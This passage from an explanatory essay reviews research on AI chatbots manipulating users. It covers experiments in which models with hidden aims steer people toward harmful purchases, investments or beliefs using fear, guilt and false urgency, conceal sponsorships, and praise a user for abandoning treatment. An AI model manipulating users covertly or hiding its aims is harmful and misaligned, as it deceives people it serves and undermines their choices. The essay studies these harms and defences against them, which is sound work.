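When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to say who is responsible for how much of it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* explains this "problem of many hands" using the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had left out lights that would have warned the captain. Dennis Thompson described the problem in 1980 in connection with public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in the 1990s.

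In Omar's case, one engineer might have added users' thumbs-up clicks to the training, a manager might have approved the release although testers were uneasy, and someone at the wellness company might have written "always be supportive" in the system prompt. If each should have known better, all three are to blame and there is no responsibility gap. An investigator with access to emails and test results could work out much of who did what. In a true gap, no one would be at fault, so an investigation could not find anyone to blame.

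The two problems can look the same from outside, and many hands can also produce a gap. Suppose the engineer reasonably relied on the testers, the testers had never heard of the wellness app, and its staff reasonably trusted the developer's safety claims. Each has a good excuse, although together they released a chatbot that praised Omar for giving up his treatment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large bureaucracies and companies produced such cases long before machine learning. Bertina and Shakeri say that responsibility for a chatbot's advice is scattered among designers, providers, regulators and the user. That describes well how things look to the user, but it doesn't show that no one is to blame.

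The opposite mistake is to blame somebody who had very little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, and the human nearest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame and protect the system and the company behind it. Suppose a clinic has a nurse approve 400 chatbot replies in an eight-hour shift, or one every 72 seconds. She misses one that congratulates a patient on stopping his medication, and the clinic dismisses her. She made a mistake, but the managers who set that pace are more to blame.

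Requiring a human to check everything can create more jobs like hers. Matthias considers such a requirement for software that looks for lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. He rejects it because anyone who could supply an expert for every case wouldn't need the software. If the clinic adopted the chatbot because it had too few nurses, having one nurse read 400 replies is unlikely to make the chatbot safe.

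### The manipulated user's own responsibility

The person most directly involved with a chatbot is usually its user. Suppose a companion chatbot tells Leo, night after night, that his sister is trying to take their mother's savings, until he moves the money into his own account. Leo took the money himself, although the chatbot had manipulated him.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a soldier who sends a drone to find a terror suspect, checks what it reports and gives the order to fire. The drone is defective, and he kills the wrong person. He bears some responsibility, but less than if he had identified and shot the person himself, because he relied on false information from the drone. Leo also acted on false information, which reduces his responsibility, but he is more responsible than the soldier because he could have looked at the bank statements or called his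 sister.

If the chatbot told Leo nothing false and only exploited an old resentment, he knew everything he needed to know, and his excuse depends on whether he could still weigh it. Renzo's account implies that people in his position usually can, since it holds that manipulators exploit a person's reasoning rather than disable it. Manipulation alone will therefore seldom excuse someone completely, but it excuses much more when the person's judgement was already impaired. Omar may have been unwell because he had stopped his medication, and if so, the chatbot praised him when he was least able to question it.

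Users have some excuse for trusting a chatbot, because companies invite anyone to use one and design it to sound trustworthy, whereas drivers must pass a test before they take to the road. The fault in a reply can also be hard to see. When Shi and colleagues showed participants the conversation about medication, a 21-year-old psychology student called the praise "heart-warming". She began to doubt it only when she read a more careful reply next to it, which Omar would not have had.

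Leo's share of the blame doesn't reduce anyone else's. If a person kills on someone's orders, both are responsible for the death. Leo owes his mother the money and an apology, and the company may still be to blame for releasing a chatbot that influenced him in this way. Dana's case differs because her purchase wronged nobody. Calling her responsible for it can only mean that she should bear the cost, and whether the shop owes her anything is partly a question for the courts.

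### Whom people blame, and how they avoid blame themselves

Shi and colleagues interviewed 34 regular chatbot users, aged 18 to 29, for 60 to 90 minutes each. Participants saw eleven scenarios, each with one manipulative and one neutral reply, but weren't told how the replies differed. The interviewers asked whether either reply seemed manipulative and, if so, who was responsible.

Whom participants blamed depended on the scenario. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight the model, two the user and two nobody. When a chatbot produced a list of academic references that looked invented, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Six held the user responsible for falling for excessive flattery, and one of them complained that users "just blindly trust" the chatbot. Earlier research had found that people overwhelmingly blame the company for dark patterns on ordinary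 websites, so people may blame a company less when a chatbot is involved.

The study is too small to show how common these opinions are. The participants were young, they judged written examples rather than advice they had acted on, and each kind of manipulation appeared in only one scenario. People may have blamed the model for the references because they had seen chatbots invent references before, rather than because of anything about that kind of manipulation. A poll also cannot establish who is to blame. Shi and colleagues think responsibility should rest with human organisations, whatever their participants said.

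Disclaimers made some participants less sure that the company was to blame. One blamed both the model and the company, but said that the disclaimer put the company "in a grey area". This reaction is understandable, since a warning gives users a reason to check what they read. But a developer who puts "this chatbot can make mistakes" under every reply can hardly claim not to have foreseen them, so the disclaimer also weakens the excuse on which the responsibility gap depends.

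People may also use a machine to distance themselves from wrongdoing. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people to report ten die rolls, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6, so they could earn more by lying. In the first experiment, with 597 participants, 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who had to write exact rules for a machine, about half of those who chose example data to train it, and about 15% of those who only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Results were very similar in a second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate.

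Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, which may have made that last figure look worse than it was. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported rolls. People seem more willing to cheat when they don't have to state the lie explicitly.

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for human and AI agents. In the die-roll task, they found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. In a tax task, where the tax went to the Red Cross, people asked machines to declare slightly less of their income than they asked humans to declare (82.9% against 85.0%). The agents' behavior differed much more. Humans carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and about 60% in the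 tax task. Those models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may behave differently. Still, the comparison shows that a company that replaces staff with software can lose employees who might refuse a dishonest order.

These experiments show that someone can get a machine to lie without telling it to, and still have a good idea of what it will do. When the researchers showed each set of training examples to a separate group of people, the most common prediction of the machine's behaviour was correct every time. A shop manager who tells an assistant to "maximise revenue from headphones" never mentions customers' worries about their careers. If the assistant then plays on Dana's worries, the manager can truthfully say that nobody told it to, but would find it much harder to claim that its behaviour was unforeseeable. The experiments don't show how managers behave,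 though, because they measured cheating rather than blame and the participants had only small sums at stake.

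## Whether a chatbot with a hidden aim changes what people believe and do

The manager who ordered the hint about the $230 headphones may be to blame even if the hint never sold an extra pair. But if such hints rarely sell anything, regulators have less reason to look for them. Sceptics think the hints probably have little effect. People ignore most attempts to persuade them, critics have overrated advertising for decades, and the average effect of nudges nearly vanished once researchers allowed for unpublished failures. According to Scientific American, the prevailing view in politics is that changing anyone's mind is exceedingly difficult.

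Much of the earlier research on AI supports the sceptics. Huang and Wang's review of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 people, described in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, found that AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailoring a political message to the reader nor letting people discuss it with a chatbot made it clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

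People also discount a persuader they distrust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased. This is only partly reassuring, because a user who doesn't know about a chatbot's aim has no reason to discount what it says.

### Persuasion by information

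Two large political studies published in December 2025 weaken the claim that people are hard to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a given position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the conversations raised it by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, and between 36% and 42% of its effect remained a month later.

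In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), people in the United States, Canada and Poland talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements usually do, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

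A sceptic can reply that these chatbots persuaded people mostly by giving them information. Hackenburg and colleagues tested several strategies and found that instructing the models to supply facts and evidence worked best. This moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Framing the argument around the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, and giving the model information about the person added less than half a point. If chatbots change minds by giving reasons, much of their influence is rational persuasion and is less worrying.

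That would be a better defence if the information had been more reliable. Fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall, but when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points and produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate. The average conversation in the study lasted nine minutes, which left participants little time to check that many claims.

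The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but wasn't more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A chatbot that tries to say as much as possible apparently runs out of true things to say and starts making false claims. Lin and colleagues found more inaccuracies from models arguing for right-wing candidates. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai write in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025) that this happened even when the models were explicitly instructed to be truthful.

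A company can also train for persuasion directly. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least twelve possible replies, and the second model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial one. It also made the open models slightly less accurate. Under Klenk's definition, this would be manipulation even when every claim is true, because the system chooses each reply for its effect rather than for the reasons it reveals.

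*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. Results from older, weaker systems are therefore a poor guide to current ones.

The sceptics' best remaining argument is that persuasive chatbots may reach few voters. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that paid participants may sustain political conversations that few people would have in ordinary life. If a conversation moves opinion by 10 points but only one voter in fifty has one, the average shift across the electorate is 0.2 points. But people who ask a shop's chatbot about headphones have already started the conversation, and they usually care less about headphone brands than about political parties. The election study also can't show what happens when the aim is hidden, because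 its participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind published in March, is the largest of the studies that hid the chatbot's aim. It reports nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The chatbot was Gemini 3 Pro.

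Americans in the finance experiment first split an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund of large companies and a riskier fund of technology firms. They then learned more about the funds, either from cards or by chatting with Gemini for at least five exchanges, and split the money again. The researchers offered them a meeting with a financial adviser, and then a $1 bonus that they could keep or stake on their plan, telling them that the stake might double, stay the same or halve.

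The policy and health experiments worked similarly. People in the policy experiment rated their support for a proposal, and could later sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. Those in the health experiment chose between two food supplements, and could ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the funds, supplements and campaign groups, and told participants so at the end.

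Each person got the information in one of three ways, chosen at random. About a third read cards that favoured one side. Another third talked to Gemini with a hidden aim, set by a system prompt that instructed it to push one side but not to invent facts or deceive anyone. The rest talked to Gemini with a hidden aim and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and making people doubt their own perception.

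Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. Suppose 20 of 100 card readers change their minds and 80 don't, so their odds of changing are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 40 of 100 chatbot users change their minds, their odds are 40 to 60, or about 0.67. Dividing 0.67 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of about 2.7, although only twice as many people changed their minds. A ratio of 1 means the chatbot did no better than the cards.

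In the finance experiments, 153 of the 435 people who began on the opposite side from the cards switched funds. With the chatbot that had only a hidden aim, 314 of 504 did, an odds ratio of 3.05 compared with the cards. With instructed tactics, the ratio was 3.44. The corresponding ratios were 1.83 and 2.10 for policy, and 0.79 and 1.42 for health. The percentages below, calculated from the study's counts, are easier to compare.

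| What participants did | One-sided cards | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy: donated from their bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: staked their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: gave up bonus for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

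The chatbot worked best in finance, where it also made people more willing to risk their bonus. Any money they risked went into the plan they had chosen, so risking it shows confidence in that plan rather than a preference for the fund Gemini promoted. In the policy experiments, both versions of the chatbot changed more views and gained more petition signatures than the cards did, but chance could explain the small differences in donations.

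In health, the chatbot with only a hidden aim did no better than the cards, and was worse at strengthening people's existing preferences. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on medical topics may have made it stick closely to the text it was given, and participants did find it repetitive. The health cards may also have been unusually convincing because they looked like reviews from other users. A company that tested its chatbot only on supplements could therefore wrongly conclude that it was harmless on investments too. Results from one country may not apply in another, since participants in India responded differently from those in Britain and America on most measures.

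### Manipulating more often without persuading more

The study measured how often Gemini used manipulative tactics separately from whether they worked. A language model judge searched Gemini's replies in the policy conversations for eight such tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the prompt asked for them, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only a hidden aim. These rates are approximate, because the judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on difficult ones. Even so, the instructions made Gemini use the tactics more often, and it used some without being asked.

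The extra tactics made little difference to the outcomes. Across the three domains and four measures of belief and behaviour, the two versions of the chatbot differed reliably in only three of twelve comparisons. Two of the three were in health, and none was in policy, where the judge had counted the tactics.

Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour. Disparaging a group of people, or casting doubt on sources such as the news media, was associated with more change in belief. Frightening people may make them less receptive, but Gemini may also have turned to fear when someone was already resisting. The researchers didn't assign individual tactics at random, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

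The efficacy figures also include honest persuasion. A participant who switched funds because Gemini explained that one fund spreads its money over 500 companies would count as a success, just like one it frightened into switching. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call the measure "persuasive" efficacy, not manipulative efficacy, and the 62% who switched funds can't all be assumed to have been manipulated.

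The experiments had no neutral chatbot either. Comparing a chatbot that has a hidden aim with a set of cards measures the effect of the aim together with the effect of being able to ask questions. Being able to ask questions may matter a good deal when the subject is investment. To isolate the effect of the aim, researchers have to compare a chatbot that has the aim with one that doesn't.

### Everyday advice with a hidden aim

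Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University made that comparison in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026). They asked 1,035 people in the United States and Britain to choose a practical question about work, money, privacy, health or relationships and discuss it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they believed a statement related to the chatbot's possible aim. The study is known as PUPPET, after its classification of manipulative tactics.

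Some chatbots had a harmful hidden aim, such as making a lonely user more dependent on the chatbot or steering someone towards a sponsored purchase. Others had a hidden aim meant to benefit the user, such as encouraging them to seek support from people they knew or pointing out cheaper alternatives. The rest were neutral. Half of each kind also had a profile of the participant, including personality and values, which made six conditions. The table gives the average change in belief. Positive numbers mean movement towards the chatbot's aim, if it had one.

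| Chatbot's aim | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +9.7 | +10.4 |
| Beneficial | −2.8 | −0.4 |
| None | +3.5 | −0.5 |

Only the chatbots with harmful aims clearly changed average beliefs. The 3.5-point change with a neutral chatbot was statistically significant on one test but not on another. The profiles made no reliable difference, which fits the small effect of personal information in the political study. However, a questionnaire is a poor substitute for years of someone's chats.

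Shen and colleagues conclude that manipulation is most dangerous when it serves harmful ends, but they also mention a less dramatic explanation for their results, which is that the harmful chatbots may have had more room to change people's minds. Someone who already believes in asking friends for help can't move much further in that direction, while someone who has never thought of relying on a chatbot can. There were also large differences between people that can't be seen in the averages. Across all six conditions, the typical belief moved nearly 16 points in one direction or the other, so some people must have moved much further than the averages in the table, and others in the opposite direction.

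The researchers also tried several existing methods for detecting manipulative language, but none closely tracked how far people's beliefs moved. This may be because the harmful and beneficial chatbots had the same instructions and drew on the same list of tactics, which included guilt, flattery and scarcity. Only the aim differed, yet one group's beliefs moved by about ten points and the other's hardly at all. A detector based only on wording would give both kinds of conversation similar scores. Even trained human raters chose the same label for a tactic in only 55% of the replies they checked.

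Language models did somewhat better when Shen and colleagues gave them the whole conversation and the person's first rating and asked them to predict the second. The correlation between predicted and actual change was at most 0.46 (1 would be perfect), which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between people. GPT-4o tended to predict too little change, and Gemini and Llama too much. So an auditor with only transcripts can't yet tell how many users a chatbot influenced, though they can count how often it uses guilt or flattery.

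### Purchases and personal problems

PUPPET measured beliefs, but Dana's complaint is about a choice. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. The financial group chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. The harmful options included a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, one with more features and a higher price than the buyer wanted, and one with a low price followed by subscription fees. The other participants decided how to handle low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend and criticism at work. Their harmful options included blaming themselves and avoiding the problem.

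Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of the chatbot was neutral. Another had a secret scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the user to one harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good one. The third had the same scoring system and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

In the financial decisions, people moved to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative chatbot. The paper gives two figures for the neutral chatbot, 28.3% and 35.8%, so the difference was somewhere between 24 and 34 percentage points. In the personal decisions, the rate was about 42% with either manipulative chatbot and 12.8% with the neutral one. People switched to the best option in 31.7% of the financial cases with the neutral chatbot, compared with about 5% with the manipulative ones.

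The list of strategies again added little, but it did make people more suspicious. Without being asked, 28.9% of participants in the financial group mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the chatbot had the list, compared with 13.2% when it had only the aim. A company that wanted to steer its customers would have done better with the simpler prompt, which worked about as well and which fewer people noticed. Most participants called the manipulative chatbots helpful.

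Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough by itself to influence people. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the prompt for the simpler chatbot also told it to consider weaknesses associated with the user's personality, which goes well beyond an instruction such as "where suitable, favour the $230 pair". Still, their results and DeepMind's together suggest that banning a list of tactics would leave much of the problem in place, because a capable model with an incentive to steer people seems to find its own ways of doing so.

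### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

All three studies of chatbots with hidden aims used volunteers who knew they were in an experiment. People who have agreed to talk to a chatbot for several turns may pay it more attention than a customer would, and some may report a change of mind because they think the researchers want one. The products were mostly invented and had no familiar brand, so people had little to go on except what the chatbot told them. Dana, by contrast, could have read reviews of the $230 pair or asked a colleague.

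The hypothetical choices probably also exaggerate the effect. In the DeepMind finance experiments, the chatbots raised the share of people who switched funds by 27 to 30 percentage points compared with the cards, but raised the share who staked their bonus by only 8 to 10. In the policy experiments, the gain was 14 to 18 points for changing sides and about 3 for donating. These measures aren't strictly comparable, but the effects were smaller when people had something to lose. Real choices can still change a great deal, as they did in the e-book experiment described earlier.

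Other limits could make the studies underestimate the effect. Participants talked once to a chatbot they had never used before, whereas a companion app may talk to the same person every night for months. The researchers avoided serious harm for ethical reasons, and Sabour and colleagues excluded people with mental health problems, who may be easier to influence. Nobody in these experiments lost their savings or stopped taking medicine, so the results can't show how often a chatbot could cause such harm. Sabour's chatbots and most of PUPPET's also ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

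The evidence is strong enough to conclude that hidden aims have some effect. Compared with a neutral chatbot, one with a harmful aim changed people's beliefs in PUPPET and their choices in Sabour's study. In both studies, people had come for advice rather than an argument. The evidence is much weaker on how large the effect is in ordinary use. An increase of 30 percentage points in harmful choices would justify strict regulation of shopping assistants. An increase of half a point might still matter across millions of customers, but it would give Dana little reason to think the hint explained her purchase.

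An experiment in a real shop could measure how much a hidden aim changes what people buy. The shop would randomly give some customers an assistant with the hidden line about the $230 headphones, and others the same assistant without it. Researchers would record what people bought with their own money, how many returned the headphones, and how many said three months later that they would buy them again. Sales alone wouldn't be enough, because an assistant might sell more of the expensive pair by explaining its real advantages. If 20% of customers normally bought that pair, the experiment would need about 6,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 22%. A large retailer could find that many quickly.

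Political influence would take longer to measure. Researchers could recruit a panel several months before an election, randomly vary the hidden instructions in the chatbot each participant normally used, and survey their opinions at intervals. They would also need to record how often participants talked about politics, which the existing studies do not report.

Companies could already run the shopping experiment, but they have little reason to publish a result that embarrasses them. Outside researchers face an ethical problem, since giving customers a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim would do to them what critics object to. A regulator could avoid this by ordering a company that already uses hidden hints to switch them off for a random half of its customers.

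## Whether labels, warnings and precautions protect users

A regulator could make the shop tell Dana about its hint instead of ordering the shop to switch it off. If manipulation is hidden influence, as Susser and colleagues define it, a notice that the shop earns most on the $230 headphones should remove most of the problem. The shop could still recommend whatever it likes, which is a reason to try disclosure before a ban.

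### How advertising reached chatbots

In May 2025 Google extended advertising on desktop computers to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. By December it had added eleven more countries, according to Maier and colleagues. OpenAI announced plans for advertising on 16 January 2026 and on 9 February began showing ads to American adults on ChatGPT's free and $8-a-month plans. Salvi and colleagues note that companies now experimenting with such advertising had earlier called it "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

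Advertising in ChatGPT has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put its annualized revenue at $1 billion by the end of August. The advertisements were available in 89 countries by 21 October, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." Each advertisement is labelled and appears separately from the answer. Advertisers don't see the conversation, but OpenAI's own software reads it. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches advertisements to the topic of the chat, the user's past chats and their past responses to advertisements. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes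 a language model that interprets the chat and proposes advertisements, separately from the system that writes the reply.

If OpenAI keeps this promise, its advertisements are much like banners on a web page, and a label works reasonably well because users can tell the advertisement from the advice. But *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users can't check whether the promise is kept, because without access to the model's training they can't know whether an answer slightly favours one product. The Center also doubts that advertisers will be content with a box beside the answer. In its January announcement, OpenAI already anticipated advertisements that users can question before they buy. Such an advertisement is no longer like a banner, because a chatbot answers the user on the advertiser's behalf.

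The rules may also change. In January OpenAI said that advertisements would not appear near sensitive topics such as health. By August it was accepting some health and finance advertisements and had changed its rules four times since March, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026).

### Labels on a chatbot that persuades

The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues also tested the effect of labelling promotion that happens inside the conversation. The participants, Americans who regularly read e-books, each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it. The software secretly made a random fifth of the titles sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others, and someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

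Some participants used a search page that put sponsored books at the top. The rest used a chatbot, which ran on one of five recent models and came in four versions. One put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The researchers told another to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. They gave the labelled version the same instructions, but warned people beforehand that it would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored". They told the concealed version to persuade people without letting them notice.

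| How people chose | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with label and warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and conceals it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The share of sponsored choices was 5.7 points lower with the label and warning, a difference that chance could explain. Labels may still have an effect, because Salvi and colleagues chose the size of the groups to detect a difference of about ten points, and their margins of error allow for a true reduction of up to about twelve. They also ran the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable than if they had recruited both groups at the same time. But even with a twelve-point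 reduction, nearly half of the participants would have chosen a sponsored book, compared with about a quarter when the chatbot described every book neutrally.

The way the chatbots persuaded people may explain why the label achieved so little. They praised the sponsored books lavishly, but choosing a sponsored book was most closely associated with the chatbots adding caveats to the other books and describing them in flat, unappealing terms. The label appears only on the sponsored book, so it doesn't draw attention to how the others are described. If an assistant tells Dana that the $120 headphones are "fine for occasional use", a label on the $230 pair won't alert her to the bias in that description. The label also didn't make the chatbots more even-handed, and they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

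People may also have seen the label and reasonably ignored it, since a label shows that the seller has an interest but not whether the product is worse. Someone who wants a thriller has little reason to reject a promising one just because a publisher paid to promote it, and in this experiment the sponsored books were as good as the rest.

The detection figures are harder to interpret than they look. After choosing, people said whether they had noticed any bias, and those who had then picked out the books they thought the system favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of those books that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. With the unlabelled persuasive chatbot, only 22.3% noticed any bias, but about 80% of the books they picked out were sponsored. The 35.1% figure for the labelled version seems surprisingly low, since people had the labels in front of them. Some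 had probably read the labels but didn't think of open promotion as bias.

Telling the chatbot to conceal its persuasion reduced sponsored choices by about a third and detection by nearly half, a trade-off that a company worried about complaints might accept. People in all the chatbot groups were more satisfied than those who used the search page. OpenAI reported in March that its advertisements had not affected its measures of users' trust. This is weak evidence that the chatbot's answers are independent of advertising, because people can trust and enjoy a chatbot that is steering them.

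### Whether people were manipulated into choices they keep

Salvi and colleagues then offered each participant a dollar in place of the book. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. If the chatbots had merely worn people down, more of those people should have taken the money. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about five points in all three groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, by 3.2 points in the group whose chatbot had only put sponsored books first, and by a negligible 1.2 points in the group that had used the search page. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the label and warning, which suggests that they had learned less from the label than from the researchers' explanation.

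A five-point fall means roughly one in seven of the people who had kept their book now gave it up. More than 60% of people in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue whose average price was $7.40, so Salvi and colleagues' conclusion that the chatbots had created genuine conviction seems too strong.

The dollar offer is the wrong way to test whether participants would have made the same choice with the relevant information and time to think, which is Tarsney's standard. Participants could keep the book or take the money, but they couldn't swap it for another book. A participant who keeps her novel after learning that the chatbot pushed it shows that she prefers it to a dollar, but she might still have preferred the one the chatbot dismissed in half a sentence. Her decision therefore doesn't show that she wasn't manipulated. Letting her choose again from a neutral list would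 have been more informative.

She might have a complaint even if she turned down the swap, because the influence was hidden when she chose and finding out later doesn't change how she made that choice. Renzo would add that the chatbot used her reasoning for somebody else's purposes, whether or not she likes the result. Conversely, some people may have given up books they wanted because they were annoyed. What people do after they learn of the influence is therefore better evidence of harm than of manipulation. Someone who would still choose the same book has lost very little, and that should count when a court sets compensation or a legislature decides how strict to be.

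### Why the chatbot shouldn't write its own label

In the book experiment, the software attached the label, so it always appeared. Chatbots that have to disclose a sponsorship themselves often don't. In one part of their test of 23 models, Wu and colleagues had the user ask to book a particular flight that was not sponsored. Every model at least sometimes suggested a sponsored flight instead, and when they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted, but it almost always failed to mention that the flight was sponsored.

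These rates depend on who judges the replies. When Maier and colleagues had three language models assess the same 1,000 replies from open models, one found concealed sponsorship in 5% of them and the other two in about a third. A law requiring chatbots to disclose sponsorship "clearly" in their own words would face the same disagreement.

A company could instead instruct the chatbot to put the customer first. When Wu and colleagues tried this, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time, even when told to serve only the customer. An inspector could not predict this from the prompt alone, and so would have to test the assistant as well as read its instructions.

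### What users can ask for

Users can sometimes also protect themselves. Maier and colleagues tested four short requests on ten open models. Asking for a neutral table worked best, cutting sponsored flight recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0%. Telling the assistant to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule cut the rate to 2.4%, and telling it to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors cut it to 3.7%. Asking it to act as an independent travel adviser left the rate at 20.1%. With two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, asking for a table reduced the rate from 53% to zero.

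The table probably helped less than the paper's title, *Just Ask for a Table*, suggests. The request also told the assistant to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked nearly as well without a table. The most helpful part seems to have been a rule for choosing that left no room for the sponsor's wishes. Such a rule is easy to write for two flights on similar schedules but harder for headphones, because Dana cares more about comfort than price and can't tell from a table which pair will give her a headache.

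The model and the user could also both see the two flights and their prices. A shop's assistant decides which products go into the table, and it could leave out the $120 pair or add a column for whatever the $230 pair does best. A company that noticed customers asking for tables could also instruct its assistant to work around them, which the researchers didn't test.

Maier and colleagues want schools to teach people to ask for comparisons. This would cost little, and Dana would lose nothing by trying it, but they concede that it wouldn't help everyone. In another part of the test, the user described being in financial distress, and the system prompt instructed the assistant to promote payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans. The two OpenAI models brought up such loans in all 200 conversations, and the open models did so in 95.8%, according to a keyword count that could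 include a few warnings against the loans. A person who needs rent money by Friday is in a poor position to shop around and may not know there is anything to compare. Maier and colleagues think only training the models to refuse would protect such users.

### Showing people the tactics

A "Sponsored" label shows that somebody paid, but not how the chatbot is trying to persuade. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that also shows people the chatbot's persuasion tactics. They asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, adapted from the one in the PUPPET study. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards risky investments. Participants sent it seven to ten messages. Before and after the conversation, they rated how far they believed a statement that the chatbot was meant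 to make them accept.

About half of them used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, which interrupted after the chatbot's third reply with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag appeared under any reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users who clicked on the reply saw the phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, how it might be working on them, and the hidden aim it might serve. A summary styled like a nutrition label counted the tactics over the whole conversation.

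People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. People who used DISARM also trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0) and were less inclined to act on its advice. They could resist the chatbot without arguing with it. About 40% of their messages contained no resistance, and fewer than one in twenty challenged the chatbot's motives.

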